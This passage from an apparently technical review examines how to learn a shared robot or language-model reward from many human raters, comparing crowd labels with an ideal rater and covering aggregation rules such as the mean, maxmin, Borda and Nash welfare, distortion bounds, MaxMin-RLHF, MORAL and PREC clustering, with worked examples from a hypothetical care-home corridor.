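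| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 75% |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 58% |

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's lead to people declaring ties. An untrained Walker mostly flails on the floor, and people often rated two such clips as equally good. The ideal rater declares a tie only when two returns are exactly equal. That never happened in this round, so it always picked a winner, even when the difference was trivial. This fits the B-Pref results, in which simulated raters who declared ties did at least as well as the ideal rater.

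Counting every tie as a mismatch also makes the two sets of labels look less alike than they are. If one in five crowd labels were a tie, the 58% match for running would mean that the crowd and the ideal rater chose the same winner in 73% of the remaining pairs.

The crowd's early lead may be smaller than it looks. After so little training, even a policy trained on the true reward has learned very little, so these ratios compare poor policies with each other. The scores near 1 for running probably mean that none of the robots could run yet. An ideal rater that declares ties on close pairs would test the explanation directly, but the experiment didn't include one.

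### Why the crowd fell behind

The researchers think the later gap arises because people struggle to compare attempts once the robot is nearly competent. Two decent attempts at walking look much alike, and people can't see small differences in speed that the ideal rater calculates exactly.

If people were increasingly guessing, however, they should have agreed with each other less as training went on. They agreed more. The study measured this with Fleiss' κ (kappa), which compares the observed agreement among raters with the agreement expected by chance:

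$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P is the probability that two randomly chosen raters give the same answer about a pair. Pₑ is the same probability if raters answered at random, choosing each option as often as the group does overall. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

For example, suppose 40% of answers are "left", 40% "right", 15% "equal" and 5% "cannot tell". Two people answering at random in those proportions would agree 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.15² + 0.05² ≈ 35% of the time. At the first round's κ of about 0.1, two raters would agree 41% of the time. At the last round's κ of 0.45, they would agree 64% of the time.

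With 50 raters per pair, independent mistakes should mostly cancel out. Even if each person were wrong 40% of the time, a majority of 50 would choose the wrong clip only about 8% of the time. By the eighth round, people agreed strongly on most of the standing pairs, yet standing has the widest gap in score of any task. So the raters seem either to have missed the same thing or to have shared an idea of good standing that differed from the benchmark's.

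We can't tell which it was from the true reward, but having new people compare the two finished policies could help. If they preferred the crowd's policy, the ideal rater's higher score would mean only that its policy better matched what the benchmark rewards. The task descriptions may not have matched the benchmark closely. In one example, the policy that the crowd had taught to walk was running, with both feet off the ground at the same time.

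The timing suggests that the gap also arose because the crowd's rewards generalised less well to behaviour that nobody had rated. The scores separated when the feedback stopped, and the policies then trained for 310,000 more steps on a fixed reward. People could correct odd behaviour as it appeared during the feedback rounds, but not afterwards.

Label agreement is also inconclusive. In the last two rounds, the crowd agreed with the ideal rater less often on walking, which fits the idea that people couldn't tell good attempts apart, but slightly more often on standing and running.

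### Are the most agreed pairs the best ones?

Metcalf and colleagues used the first-round labels to test whether agreement is a sign of quality, in which case a team could collect many answers and keep only the pairs on which people agree. They trained on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, or 100 chosen at random.

| Task | Random | Most agreed | Least agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
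| Stand | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Run | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.87 |

Choosing pairs at random worked better than choosing the pairs with the most agreement for standing, and much better for walking. The pairs with the least agreement gave the worst results on all three tasks, so agreement is somewhat informative. But people tend to agree when the difference is obvious, and fitting a reward only to obvious differences gives it little information about close cases. Including pairs with different levels of agreement also keeps more of the ties, which may have been the crowd's main advantage at this stage.

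This was a weak test of the idea because only about 30 pairs had even moderate agreement in the first round. The "most agreed" set therefore included many pairs that people disagreed on, and it shared 27 pairs with the "least agreed" set.

### A vote of 50 reward models

The crowd in that experiment voted on labels, whereas Ji and Chen's 2025 study Pref-GUIDE fitted a reward to each person's feedback and then combined the rewards by voting. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 50 people watched game characters learn three visual games and rated them continuously on a scale from −1 to 1. Each person spent five minutes on Bowling and ten minutes each on Find Treasure and Hide and Seek.

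The ratings were inconsistent over time. The same person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical behaviour at different moments, probably because they expected more as the character improved. Ji and Chen therefore compared only ratings made close together:

1. The software takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover about five seconds, and compares each with every other, giving 45 pairs. The window then moves along.
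2. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie.
3. A Bradley–Terry fit turns each person's pairs into a reward model.
4. All 50 reward models judge pairs of clips, including clips that other people rated. The software averages their votes into a label between 0 and 1 and fits a new reward to these labels.

Averaging preserves the size of the majority. If 28 of the 50 models prefer clip A, the averaged label is about 0.56, and the new reward fits it best by scoring A slightly higher than the other clip, with a gap of 0.24. A binary majority vote would give A a label of 1, the same as if all 50 had agreed, and fitting that label would make the gap as wide as possible.

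After the people left, the characters kept training on the learned rewards for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the other games. The averaged vote led to better play than individual rewards in all three games. In Find Treasure and Hide and Seek, it also led to better play than a reward that experts had written using distances and the area explored; Bowling had no expert-written reward.

Individual rewards depended more than the vote did on who gave the ratings. With ratings from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, individual rewards led to better play in every game than an older method that predicts the ratings directly. With ratings from all 50 people, individual rewards did slightly worse than that method in Find Treasure. The vote worked about equally well with both groups.

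Some of the vote's advantage over individual rewards may come from its use of 50 people's data rather than from the voting rule. A single reward fitted to everyone's pairs is a fairer comparison. The vote beat this pooled reward in Find Treasure and Hide and Seek but lost to it in Bowling. Binary majority voting did worse than averaged voting in all three games.

Ji and Chen think pooling works less well when different people give conflicting labels to similar clips. The Bowling result fits this. Bowling's rounds are short, the picture changes little, and people's ratings drifted less than in the other games, so there may have been fewer conflicts for a vote to resolve. But three games are too few to be confident about when pooling will do better.

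The researchers also counted how often each person's reward model was on the winning side. The best test-takers were on the winning side only slightly more often than the worst, though we might expect a larger difference if they were much better judges. The difference was widest in Hide and Seek, where the top 15 people supplied 31.0% of the winning votes and the bottom 15 supplied 29.0%, so a top scorer was on the winning side about 7% more often than a bottom scorer. Reliability weights based on agreement would have changed little, because they would have been almost equal.

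This study had no ideal rater, so we don't know how close the vote came to one. Beating an expert-written reward isn't the same as matching an ideal rater, because the expert's reward may have been poor. While people were giving ratings, each character also received the game's own reward for finishing the task, so the ratings weren't its only source of feedback.

### One model for many homes

Questions of taste often have no true reward. In *Don't Park There! Learning Socially-Appropriate Robot Parking Spots in the Home*, Bryant, Sadhwani and colleagues (2026) studied where a household robot should wait when nobody needs it. Their 84 participants worked for a technology company and had lived with Amazon's Astro robot for at least two weeks. Each participant marked good and bad waiting places on a map of their own home, and the researchers counted unmarked areas as neutral. This gave 47,618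 possible spots, of which 23% were good and 42% were bad.

The team trained one neural network on everyone's maps. For each spot, it uses the walls, clutter and open floor within a 3.2-metre square to estimate the probability that a resident would call the spot bad, neutral or good. The spot's score is the probability of "good" plus half the probability of "neutral". The network predicted residents' marks significantly better than an earlier rule that only keeps the robot out of likely walking paths.

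In this design, each resident's marks are the standard for their own home, so people aren't scored against a designer's reward. It also shows how people who want the robot in different places can share a model, because the model can respond to differences between their homes. But each participant judged only their own home, so we can't tell how much two people would disagree about the same room.

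The final score also hides disagreement, as a single pooled reward does. A spot that half the residents would call good and half bad scores 0.5, the same as one everybody considers neutral. The network's three probabilities do distinguish these cases, so a robot could use them to identify controversial spots and ask before parking there.

### Judging robot arms at seven institutions

People can also use comparisons to rank finished policies. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested seven general-purpose policies on physical robot arms at seven academic institutions. For each comparison, an evaluator arranged a scene, wrote an instruction and ran two policies one after the other without knowing which they were. The evaluator then gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained why. Evaluators made 612 of these comparisons.

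Evaluators chose their own tasks, which causes trouble for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Two policies may both succeed at an easy task and both fail at a hard one, so a comparison on either says little about which is better. The team's model therefore assumes that each comparison belongs to one of several hidden kinds of task:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_t \nu_t \, a_t \, (1 - b_t)$$

Here νₜ is the share of comparisons that belong to kind t, and aₜ and bₜ are the chances that policies A and B succeed at it. These chances depend on the policy's overall ability, the difficulty of the task and how well the policy suits that kind of task. If both policies succeed 95% of the time, each has only a 5% chance of being the only one to succeed. If A succeeds 70% of the time and B 40%, those chances are 42% for A and 12% for B, so the comparison is much more informative. The software estimates all these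 quantities from the comparisons alone.

To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 runs in total. The average progress scores gave an "oracle" ranking. The ranking from comparisons was closer to it than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. The new model also did better than ordinary Bradley–Terry, and the rankings were good after about 100 comparisons, or 200 runs.

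Unlike the ideal rater, this oracle consists of human judgements. It also used the same evaluators and tasks as the comparisons, which gave the comparisons an advantage over the conventional test. The result is good evidence that varied tasks are better than a few fixed ones for ranking general-purpose policies, but it doesn't measure how accurate the evaluators were.

With the robot arms, evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but still clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently. An ideal rater that used progress as its true reward would have called these pairs ties. The reverse happened with the flailing Walker, where people saw ties but the ideal rater picked winners.

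## Which rule should set one shared reward when raters want different things?

In a hypothetical care home, a robot carries meals along a corridor, and the managers have to set its speed. Sixty percent of the residents are waiting for their meals and want them hot, while 40% use walking frames in the corridor and fear a collision. Nobody is mistaken about what they want, so collecting more answers or weighting raters by reliability won't settle the speed. Somebody has to decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

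Suppose for now that we can measure how good each speed is for each resident on a common scale, called utility.

| Speed | Waiting (60%) | Walking (40%) | Mean | Worst-off | Geometric mean | Borda count | Majority votes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Medium | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Slow | 2 | 10 | 5.2 | 2 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Slow has the highest mean. Going from fast to slow lowers each waiting resident's score by 3 points and raises each walker's by 9, so the residents gain overall. Someone who didn't know which resident they would be could reasonably choose slow too. But the mean doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum score. If the waiting residents valued fast delivery at 15, fast would have the highest mean, even though it leaves the walkers at 1.

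Maxmin chooses the behaviour under which the worst-off person does best, so it picks medium. This suits a machine that can injure people, because hot soup doesn't make up for a broken hip. But maxmin ignores everyone except the worst-off, so it would still choose medium over a speed worth 3.9 to the walkers and 100 to everyone else.

The geometric mean, or Nash welfare, multiplies utilities instead of adding them. For slow, it is 2^0.6 × 10^0.4 = 3.8. Doubling a person's utility counts the same whether they started at 1 or at 5, which helps people who have little without ignoring the rest. However, the result depends on where zero is set. Adding 5 to all of the waiting residents' utilities changes none of their preferences, but it switches the rule's choice from medium to slow.

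Pairwise majority picks the behaviour that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. Fast wins both of its votes by 60 to 40. This rule needs no measure of utility, and nobody gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel. But it gives a walker's loss of 9 points no more weight than a waiting resident's gain of 3. With three or more groups, majorities can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no behaviour wins.

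A pooled reward follows the Borda count when the questions cover all pairs evenly, and here the Borda count gives the same winner as the majority. Now suppose the recordings also show the robot crawling. The waiting residents rank crawling last, and the walkers rank it just above fast because it blocks their way. Medium now scores 2.0, while fast and slow each score 1.8, so medium wins even though nobody has changed their mind about the original speeds. Borda favours behaviours that few people rank low, which is often sensible, but adding clips that nobody wants can change the winner.

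### Whose preference is stronger?

We can't read the utilities off the raters' choices. An error-free walker who prefers slow to fast by 9 points gives the same answer as one who prefers it by 0.1, and even Bradley–Terry raters leave the constant and the scale of their rewards open. The rules differ in how much this matters:

| Rule | Same choice if we add a constant to one group's utilities? | Same choice if we multiply one group's utilities? |
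|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Not always |
| Geometric mean | Not always | Yes |
| Maxmin | Not always | Not always |
| Majority and Borda, with error-free raters | Yes | Yes |

If the scale of each rater's rewards is unknown, a careful rater can't be distinguished from one with strong feelings. Suppose the waiting residents had a β of 3 and the walkers a β of 1. Software that assumed β = 1 for everyone would triple its estimates of the waiting residents' rewards, and the option with the highest mean reward would switch from slow to fast.

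An engineer can put everyone's rewards on a common range in several ways. The table shows the mean for each speed.

| Speed | Original utilities | Divided by each group's best | Stretched from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3.4 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 4.0 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Slow | 5.2 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Rescaling each group's rewards to run from 0 to 1 assumes that everyone has as much at stake between their worst and best options. A resident who might get lukewarm soup then counts as much as one who might fall. Dividing each group's rewards by its highest reward assumes that zero means the same to everyone and that everyone's best outcome is equally good. A team might defend either assumption as equal treatment, but neither method measures how strongly people feel.

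### What it takes to learn the average

Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, weighted sums are the only way of combining rewards that gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the raters' choices. This rules out maxmin and Nash welfare unless something other than the comparisons fixes each person's zero, such as an agreement that "no delivery" is worth zero to everyone. They favour weighting people equally, because unequal weights need a strong justification. But their model gives all raters the same β, so it assumes their rewards are already on a common scale.

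Software can't recover the average reward from anonymous answers. But if two answers are known to come from the same person, it can estimate how much reward differences vary between people and partly correct the usual fit.

If one rater of every type answers every pair, the software can learn the average exactly, given unlimited data and Bradley–Terry raters. It keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. Multiplying the raters' probabilities gives

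$$\frac{P(\text{all prefer } a)}{P(\text{all prefer } b)} = e^{\sum_u [r_u(a) - r_u(b)]}$$

where r_u is the reward of type u. For example, one waiting resident and one walker, both with β = 1, compare medium with fast. They both choose medium 25.6% of the time and both choose fast 3.5% of the time. The ratio is 7.4, or e², so the reward differences add up to 2 in favour of medium. The true differences are −1 for the waiting resident and +3 for the walker, which do add up to 2.

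The method discards the 71% of answers in which the two disagree. Shirali and colleagues proved that this waste is unavoidable with more than three types if the software trains the policy directly on the answers and must find the right policy as the number of answers grows without limit. Fitting a separate reward for each type and averaging them uses all the data, but takes more training and storage. Discarding disagreements also relies on raters making mistakes, since error-free raters from our two groups would never agree on medium against fast.

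In a test with a language model, one simulated type of rater preferred long text, another short text and the third medium-length text. A reward fitted to unanimous labels matched the average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for an ordinary pooled reward. The simulation redrew the three raters' answers until they agreed, so the unanimous labels required many more answers.

### How much welfare can the pooled reward lose?

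*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by dividing the best possible average utility by the average utility that a method achieves. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible groups of raters. In our corridor, with error-free raters, the pooled reward makes the robot choose fast, so the ratio is 5.2/3.4, or about 1.5.

Noisy answers can reduce the loss. With β = 1, medium beats fast by 54% to 46% and slow by 53% to 47%, because the waiting residents prefer fast to medium only slightly and often pick medium by mistake. Borda and majority both choose medium, and the ratio falls to 1.3. The errors give some information about how strongly raters feel, but not enough to show that slow has the highest mean.

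Gölz and colleagues put every utility between 0 and 1 and give all raters the same β. They proved that if each person answers one question, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This bound is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. Our residents' utilities go up to 10, so their β of 1 corresponds to β = 10 here. At that value, every method has some group of raters for whom it achieves only a fifth of the best possible average utility. Asking each person more questions doesn't lower the bound for Borda or most other standard voting rules.

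For large β, Borda's distortion is at least about β, which is twice the unavoidable minimum, and at most on the order of β². A rule called maximal lotteries achieves the minimum. It picks a random mix of behaviours that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. If one behaviour beats all the others, the rule always picks that one, so with error-free raters our robot would still drive fast.

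The pooled reward can do much worse when training must also keep the policy close to an earlier one, as is usual for language models. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if the two members of each pair are not drawn independently. The maximal-lotteries approach keeps its guarantee. Both problems could affect large robot models if engineers fine-tune them in the same way. These are worst cases, so we can infer little from them about the loss in a typical group.

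### Requirements a rule should meet

Instead of adding up utilities, we can list conditions that any acceptable rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* considers two main ones. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers a to b, the reward ranks a higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a possible reward function matches the majority preference on every pair, the learned reward ranks the options as that function does.

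With linear rewards, the Bradley–Terry fit can violate both the majority condition and unanimous preferences. Fitting the reward to the majority's choice on each pair fixes the first problem, but the paper proves that any rule using only majority choices can override a unanimous preference. This happens because a weighted sum of features can't produce every ranking. When it can't produce the ideal one, the rule must select another, and majority choices alone don't indicate which preferences were unanimous.

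The paper's own rule meets both conditions:

1. It counts how many other options each option beats by majority.
2. It rules out any ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference.
3. It gives first place to the option with the most wins among those that some linear reward can rank first.
4. It fills each later place in the same way, keeping the earlier places fixed.

In the corridor, this rule gives the order fast, medium, slow, if the reward's features allow it. The rule is efficient in theory, but the number of small optimisation problems grows with the square of the number of clips, so 1,000 clips would require about a million. It also requires the majority's choice on every pair, and robot datasets often have only one answer per pair. The paper suggests estimating the missing votes by sampling, or by first fitting a reward to each rater.

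These results are theoretical. The constraint-based algorithm in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* has since violated the two conditions less often than the linear Bradley–Terry fit on synthetic and real preference data. But a robot that has to weigh risks also needs to know how much better one option is than another, which neither condition addresses.

### Training for the worst-off group

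In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved that a policy trained on one pooled reward falls short of the best policy for a minority group by at least a constant times ε(1 − η). Here η is the group's share of the raters, and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The bound grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences get more distinctive.

The theorem, presented as an impossibility result, compares the shared policy with one made for a single group. If the groups' best policies differ, any shared policy, including a maxmin policy, will fall short of that standard for at least one group. The theorem therefore shows a drawback of sharing a policy, but it doesn't show that maxmin is the right rule for choosing one.

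The method first sorts raters into a chosen number of groups, each with its own reward model. It assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's answers, refits the models and repeats. During training, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward.

In their main tests, GPT-4 stood in for the raters and a language model wrote the replies. When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. At a ratio of 10 to 1, it predicted the majority's choices with 72% accuracy and the minority's with 42%, which is worse than guessing. The next table shows how often each trained model's replies beat the original model's, averaged over three pairs of groups.

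| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 57% | 57% |
| One reward, equal groups | 55% | 53% |
| One reward, first group ten times as large | 55% | 45% |

The maxmin method learned its rewards from groups of equal size, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. The advantage there is only 2 to 4 percentage points, and each test used 50 prompts.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that maxmin training works poorly when the worst-off group is also small. When they repeated a test on film reviews, the minority's results came close to the majority's only once the minority made up about 20% of the raters. Maxmin training fits each group's reward to that group's answers alone, so a small group gets an inaccurate reward. Their alternative learns common features from everyone's answers and uses each group's answers only to set the weights on those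 features. It improved win rates by up to 20%, again with language models.

Neither method solves the unknown-zero problem. Comparisons don't determine the constant added to each group's reward, so which group the software identifies as worst-off may depend on an arbitrary choice of constants.

A team that finds maxmin too extreme can choose something in between. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe a family of rules for combining the rewards r₁ to r_N of N people:

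$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

As α approaches 0, this formula gives the mean reward, and as α goes to minus infinity, it gives the lowest reward. At α = −0.1, our robot would still drive slowly, because slow scores 4.5 and medium scores 4.0. At α = −0.5, it would drive at medium speed, because slow scores 3.0 and medium scores 4.0. The formula makes the choice explicit, but the managers still have to pick α.

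### Changes that nobody would oppose

*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) avoids comparing one rater's utility with another's. It starts from an existing policy and looks for one that is at least as good for every rater. Each rater ranks a sample of the robot's behaviours. The software then moves probability from one behaviour to another only if no rater ranks the new one lower, and trains the policy towards the resulting mix.

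This kind of shift can't lower any rater's expected reward, whatever reward values underlie their ranking. It therefore can't lower the mean, the minimum or any other measure of social welfare that never falls when somebody gains.

They tested the idea on a simulated point robot crossing a flat area, with two simulated raters. Both preferred short paths, but only one wanted the robot to avoid certain grey regions. The table shows how much the reward changed from the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of that policy's reward.

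| Method | First rater | Second rater | Equal mixture of both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a weighted sum of the true rewards | +0.84 | −0.40 | +0.55 |
| Self-play on the raters' comparisons | +1.80 | −0.22 | +1.77 |
| Stochastic dominance | +0.62 | +0.44 | +1.09 |

Only stochastic dominance helped both raters, but self-play improved more on the mixture. A policy can improve on the starting point under every welfare function and still be far from the best policy under each of them.

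The result also depends heavily on the starting policy. If our robot already drives at one of the three original speeds, any change makes one group worse off, so the robot keeps that speed. If it starts by crawling, it can switch to medium or slow but not to fast. Adding raters usually leaves fewer changes that everyone accepts. The method is a safe way to remove behaviour that nobody likes, but it leaves conflicts between raters to whoever chose the starting policy.

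### Answers meant to sway the result

Raters who know the rule may have a reason to misreport what they want. Under maxmin, the walkers could claim that medium is worth 1 to them instead of 4. The lowest utilities would then be 1 for fast, 1 for medium and 2 for slow, so maxmin would choose slow, the walkers' favourite.

Park and colleagues give a similar example with raters who report probabilities. One rater gives option 1 a probability of 60%, and everyone else gives it 20%. The rule takes the lowest probability reported for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Option 1 ends up with 33%. If the first rater instead reports 87%, option 1 ends up with the 60% that rater wanted.

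One remedy for dishonest reports adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges each person for the loss their report causes to everyone else. Suppose three waiting residents and two walkers report their utilities, and the robot adopts the speed with the highest total. Honest reports total 17 for fast, 20 for medium and 26 for slow, so the robot chooses slow. A waiting resident who claims that fast is worth 100 changes the outcome to fast and gains 3 points. But the other four residents' combined utility falls from 24 to 12, so the liar has to pay 12. The resident therefore does better by reporting honestly, and in this example honest residents pay nothing.

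Park and colleagues proved that their version makes honest reporting each rater's best strategy, whatever the others report, but they didn't test it on people. It also requires an organisation that can charge its raters, which would be awkward in a care home. Payments also bring back the problem of comparing people, since the same charge matters much less to a wealthy resident than to a poor one.

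### Letting one person set the weights

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) separates learning what each expert values from deciding how to balance those values. The software infers one reward from each expert's demonstrations, then divides it by the return of a policy trained to imitate that expert, so that the rewards have similar scales. Another rater then compares pairs of the agent's attempts, and the software uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight that rater gives each reward.

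The tests used simulated raters and game characters on grids. In one test, the character had to make deliveries while balancing the norms of two experts, one who helped people and one who cleaned up. Both experts also avoided breaking vases. With 25 comparisons for each balance of priorities, the method learned policies that closely matched most of the requested balances. The match was much worse when 10% of the answers were random.

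The team then had the final rater always prefer the attempt that broke more vases. The character still broke fewer vases as training went on. The weights can't be negative, so the final rater could change the balance between the experts but couldn't reverse anything they agreed on. This protection works only if every expert's reward encourages the safe behaviour.

MORAL is good for carrying out a compromise, but one person still chooses which compromise. Weighted sums also can't reach every compromise. In the corridor, slow wins if the waiting group gets less than 75% of the weight and fast wins if it gets more, so no weighting makes medium the only winner.

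### One robot, many people

The maxmin results above come from language models, and the stochastic-dominance and MORAL results come from a simulated point robot and game characters. All of them used simulated raters. Chakraborty and colleagues also ran robot navigation experiments and argue that their findings apply to reinforcement learning in general. The theorems apply to robots more easily because they treat the options abstractly, so an option can be a chatbot's reply or a robot's whole run. They don't cover the practical difficulty of learning a reward for long sequences of movements.

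A chatbot can avoid some conflicts by giving different users different replies (the next section discusses serving groups separately). But a robot can move at only one speed at a time, and that speed affects everyone in the corridor, including visitors who never rated anything. If the software collects answers only from people waiting for meals, none of these rules will protect the people walking there.

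The mean is also easier to use when a robot acts over many steps. The average of people's total rewards equals the total of their average rewards, so an engineer can average the rewards at each step and train the robot as usual. Maxmin can't be applied one step at a time like this. Suppose a robot can give one resident 10 points on the first step and the other resident 10 points on the second, or give both of them 1 point on each step. Taking turns leaves each resident with 10 points instead of 2. But if the robot's reward at each step is the lower of the two residents' points, taking turns earns a total of 0 and the worse plan earns 2. A maxmin robot therefore has to keep track of each group's total over the whole run.

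When injury is possible, managers could set a minimum that every group must reach, then use the mean to choose among the remaining behaviours. In our corridor, only medium meets a minimum of 3. Someone must still judge how bad each outcome is for each person, but only near the point of harm, where physical measurements can help. For example, the simulated bed-bathing robot described earlier had limits based on the force at which contact becomes painful.

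## When are several rewards better than one?

A robot that serves one person at a time doesn't need a reward that suits everybody. An exoskeleton, for example, can prioritize saving energy for one wearer and stability for another. But separate rewards help only if people's tastes differ consistently.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe a choice that splits people 51 to 49. A system that always gives the majority's option leaves 49% of people unhappy every time. If it picks at random in the same proportions, everybody is unhappy about half the time. A system that knows whom it is serving can satisfy them all, unless the split comes from random error:

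| Why the answers split | Choices matched by one reward | Choices matched by one reward per person |
|---|---|---|
| 51% always want A, 49% always want B | 51% | 100% |
| 95% always want A, 5% always want B | 95% | 100% |
| Everyone picks A 51% of the time, at random | 51% | 51% |

These figures assume that the system already knows each person's reward. In practice it has to learn the rewards from a limited number of labels, and every extra reward divides the labels further. Suppose 30 people each label 50 clips:

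| Rewards | Average labels per reward | Policies to check before release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1 | It averages away people's differences |
| 5 | 300 | 5 | People in the same group still differ |
| 30 | 50 | 30 | Each reward has too few labels |

Checking a policy is expensive when the robot can hurt somebody. Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example of medical exoskeletons, for which US rules require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer with a different learned policy for every wearer might have to repeat much of that work for each policy.

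### Learning a few group rewards

Their method, PREC (Preference-based Reward Clustering), learns a small number of rewards, which the manufacturer chooses in advance. Users label single segments good or bad instead of comparing pairs, and the software records which user gave each label. It then works as follows:

1. A neural network, the encoder, learns to predict how each action will change the robot's situation. It uses everybody's recordings but none of their labels, so it can't pick up raters' mistakes. Its weights then stay fixed.
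2. Each group has its own small network, the decoder, which turns the encoder's output into a reward. The chance that a user in the group calls a segment good is a logistic function of the segment's average reward.
3. The software calculates how probable each user's labels are under each group's reward, and assigns the user to the group that fits best.
4. It refits the decoders to the new groups and goes back to step 3, for eight rounds in all.
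5. Reinforcement learning trains one policy per group from the stored recordings.

Assigning a user to a group takes far fewer labels than learning a reward for that user. Suppose group A's reward typically gives each of the user's labels a probability of 0.60, and group B's gives it 0.55. A single label favours A by only 1.09 to 1, but 50 labels together favour it by nearly 80 to 1.

Small groups cause trouble in step 4. Two users with 50 labels each supply only 100 labels, and a decoder that fits their quirks may attract the wrong users in the next round. PREC therefore lets a little of everybody else's data "leak" into each group. When the software refits group k, the labels of user i have the weight

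$$\omega_{ik} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if user } i \text{ is in group } k \\ 0.05 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a population of 30, a group of two then has 100 labels of its own at full weight and 1,400 from outsiders at a weight of 0.05, which count as another 70. Outsiders' labels make up 41% of the total weight, compared with 5% for a group of 15. The leak therefore steadies the rewards of small groups and hardly affects those of large ones, but it also pulls a small minority's reward towards everybody else's.

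Kim and colleagues proved that repeating steps 3 and 4 never worsens the overall fit by the method's own measure, as long as each refit improves the decoders and the groups' assumed sizes stay fixed. The fit therefore levels off, though not necessarily at the best grouping.

### Did the groups serve people better?

The tests used 30 simulated users and four simulated robots. Each user gave different weights to three qualities of movement. For the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, these were low energy use, stable posture and a regular gait. For the four-legged Ant and the running HalfCheetah, they were stable posture, steady direction and closeness to a target speed. A user rated a segment good if its weighted score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.5.

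To see whether PREC put similar users together, the researchers calculated silhouette scores from the users' true weights. For each user, let a be the average distance to the others in their own group, and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

It is close to 1 if the user is much nearer to their own group than to another, 0 if the two distances are equal, and negative if the user is nearer to the other group. The table shows averages over the four robots, with 50 labels per user.

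| Method | Two groups | Three groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| A separate network for each user, then grouping | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Separate weights for each user on the three true qualities, then grouping | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

With five groups, PREC scored 0.54, which means that a typical user was a little under half as far from their own group as from the next one. The best alternative scored 0.27, which means that a typical user was nearly three-quarters as far, even though it had the three true qualities as inputs and PREC did not. The alternative estimates each user separately before grouping them, so errors from sparse labels carry over into the groups. With only two groups, it did almost as well as PREC.

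The researchers then trained policies and measured users' satisfaction with them by the mean, the mean of the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean. Users gave 50 labels each for Hopper and Walker2d and 100 each for the other two robots. With unaltered labels, PREC with three or five groups did best on all three measures for every robot, and two groups usually came close. The method of Xue and colleagues, which learns one heavily regularised reward, tended to beat plain pooling but still did worse than PREC. Learning a separate reward for each user also did worse than PREC. These results largely held when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

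The leak had its largest effect on the worst-off users on Walker2d, raising their average satisfaction from 0.36 to 0.48. On the other three robots, it raised the worst-off users' satisfaction by only about 0.01 to 0.03. Replacing the shared encoder with an ordinary network lowered mean satisfaction on Hopper from 0.77 to 0.64. Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because there were only three samples of 30 users and one published figure for Ant is impossible, since it puts the geometric mean above the ordinary mean.

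Individual rewards gain the advantage when each user provides more labels. Kim and colleagues varied the number of labels for only one robot, Hopper. PREC had a large lead in mean satisfaction at 10 to 50 labels per user, but individual rewards had the highest mean and geometric mean at 500. Pooling was among the best methods for the worst-off users when labels were few, but it became much worse for them between 100 and 500 labels. Perhaps a pooled reward fitted to little data is too vague to favour anyone, and matches the larger groups' preferences more closely as data accumulates.

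These tests used simulated users and no physical robot. The simulated users disagreed less sharply than people can, since their weights were never negative and so no user disliked a quality that another wanted. They also all used the same cutoff of 0.5 for "good". Real people may be strict or lenient, so PREC could put two people with the same tastes in different groups because one is harder to please.

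### Separating groups when labels are anonymous

PREC can form groups because its data show which labels came from the same person. Chhan and colleagues also relied on raters' identities when they used reliability weights to find a minority. Without identities, two very different crowds can give exactly the same answers to pairwise comparisons.

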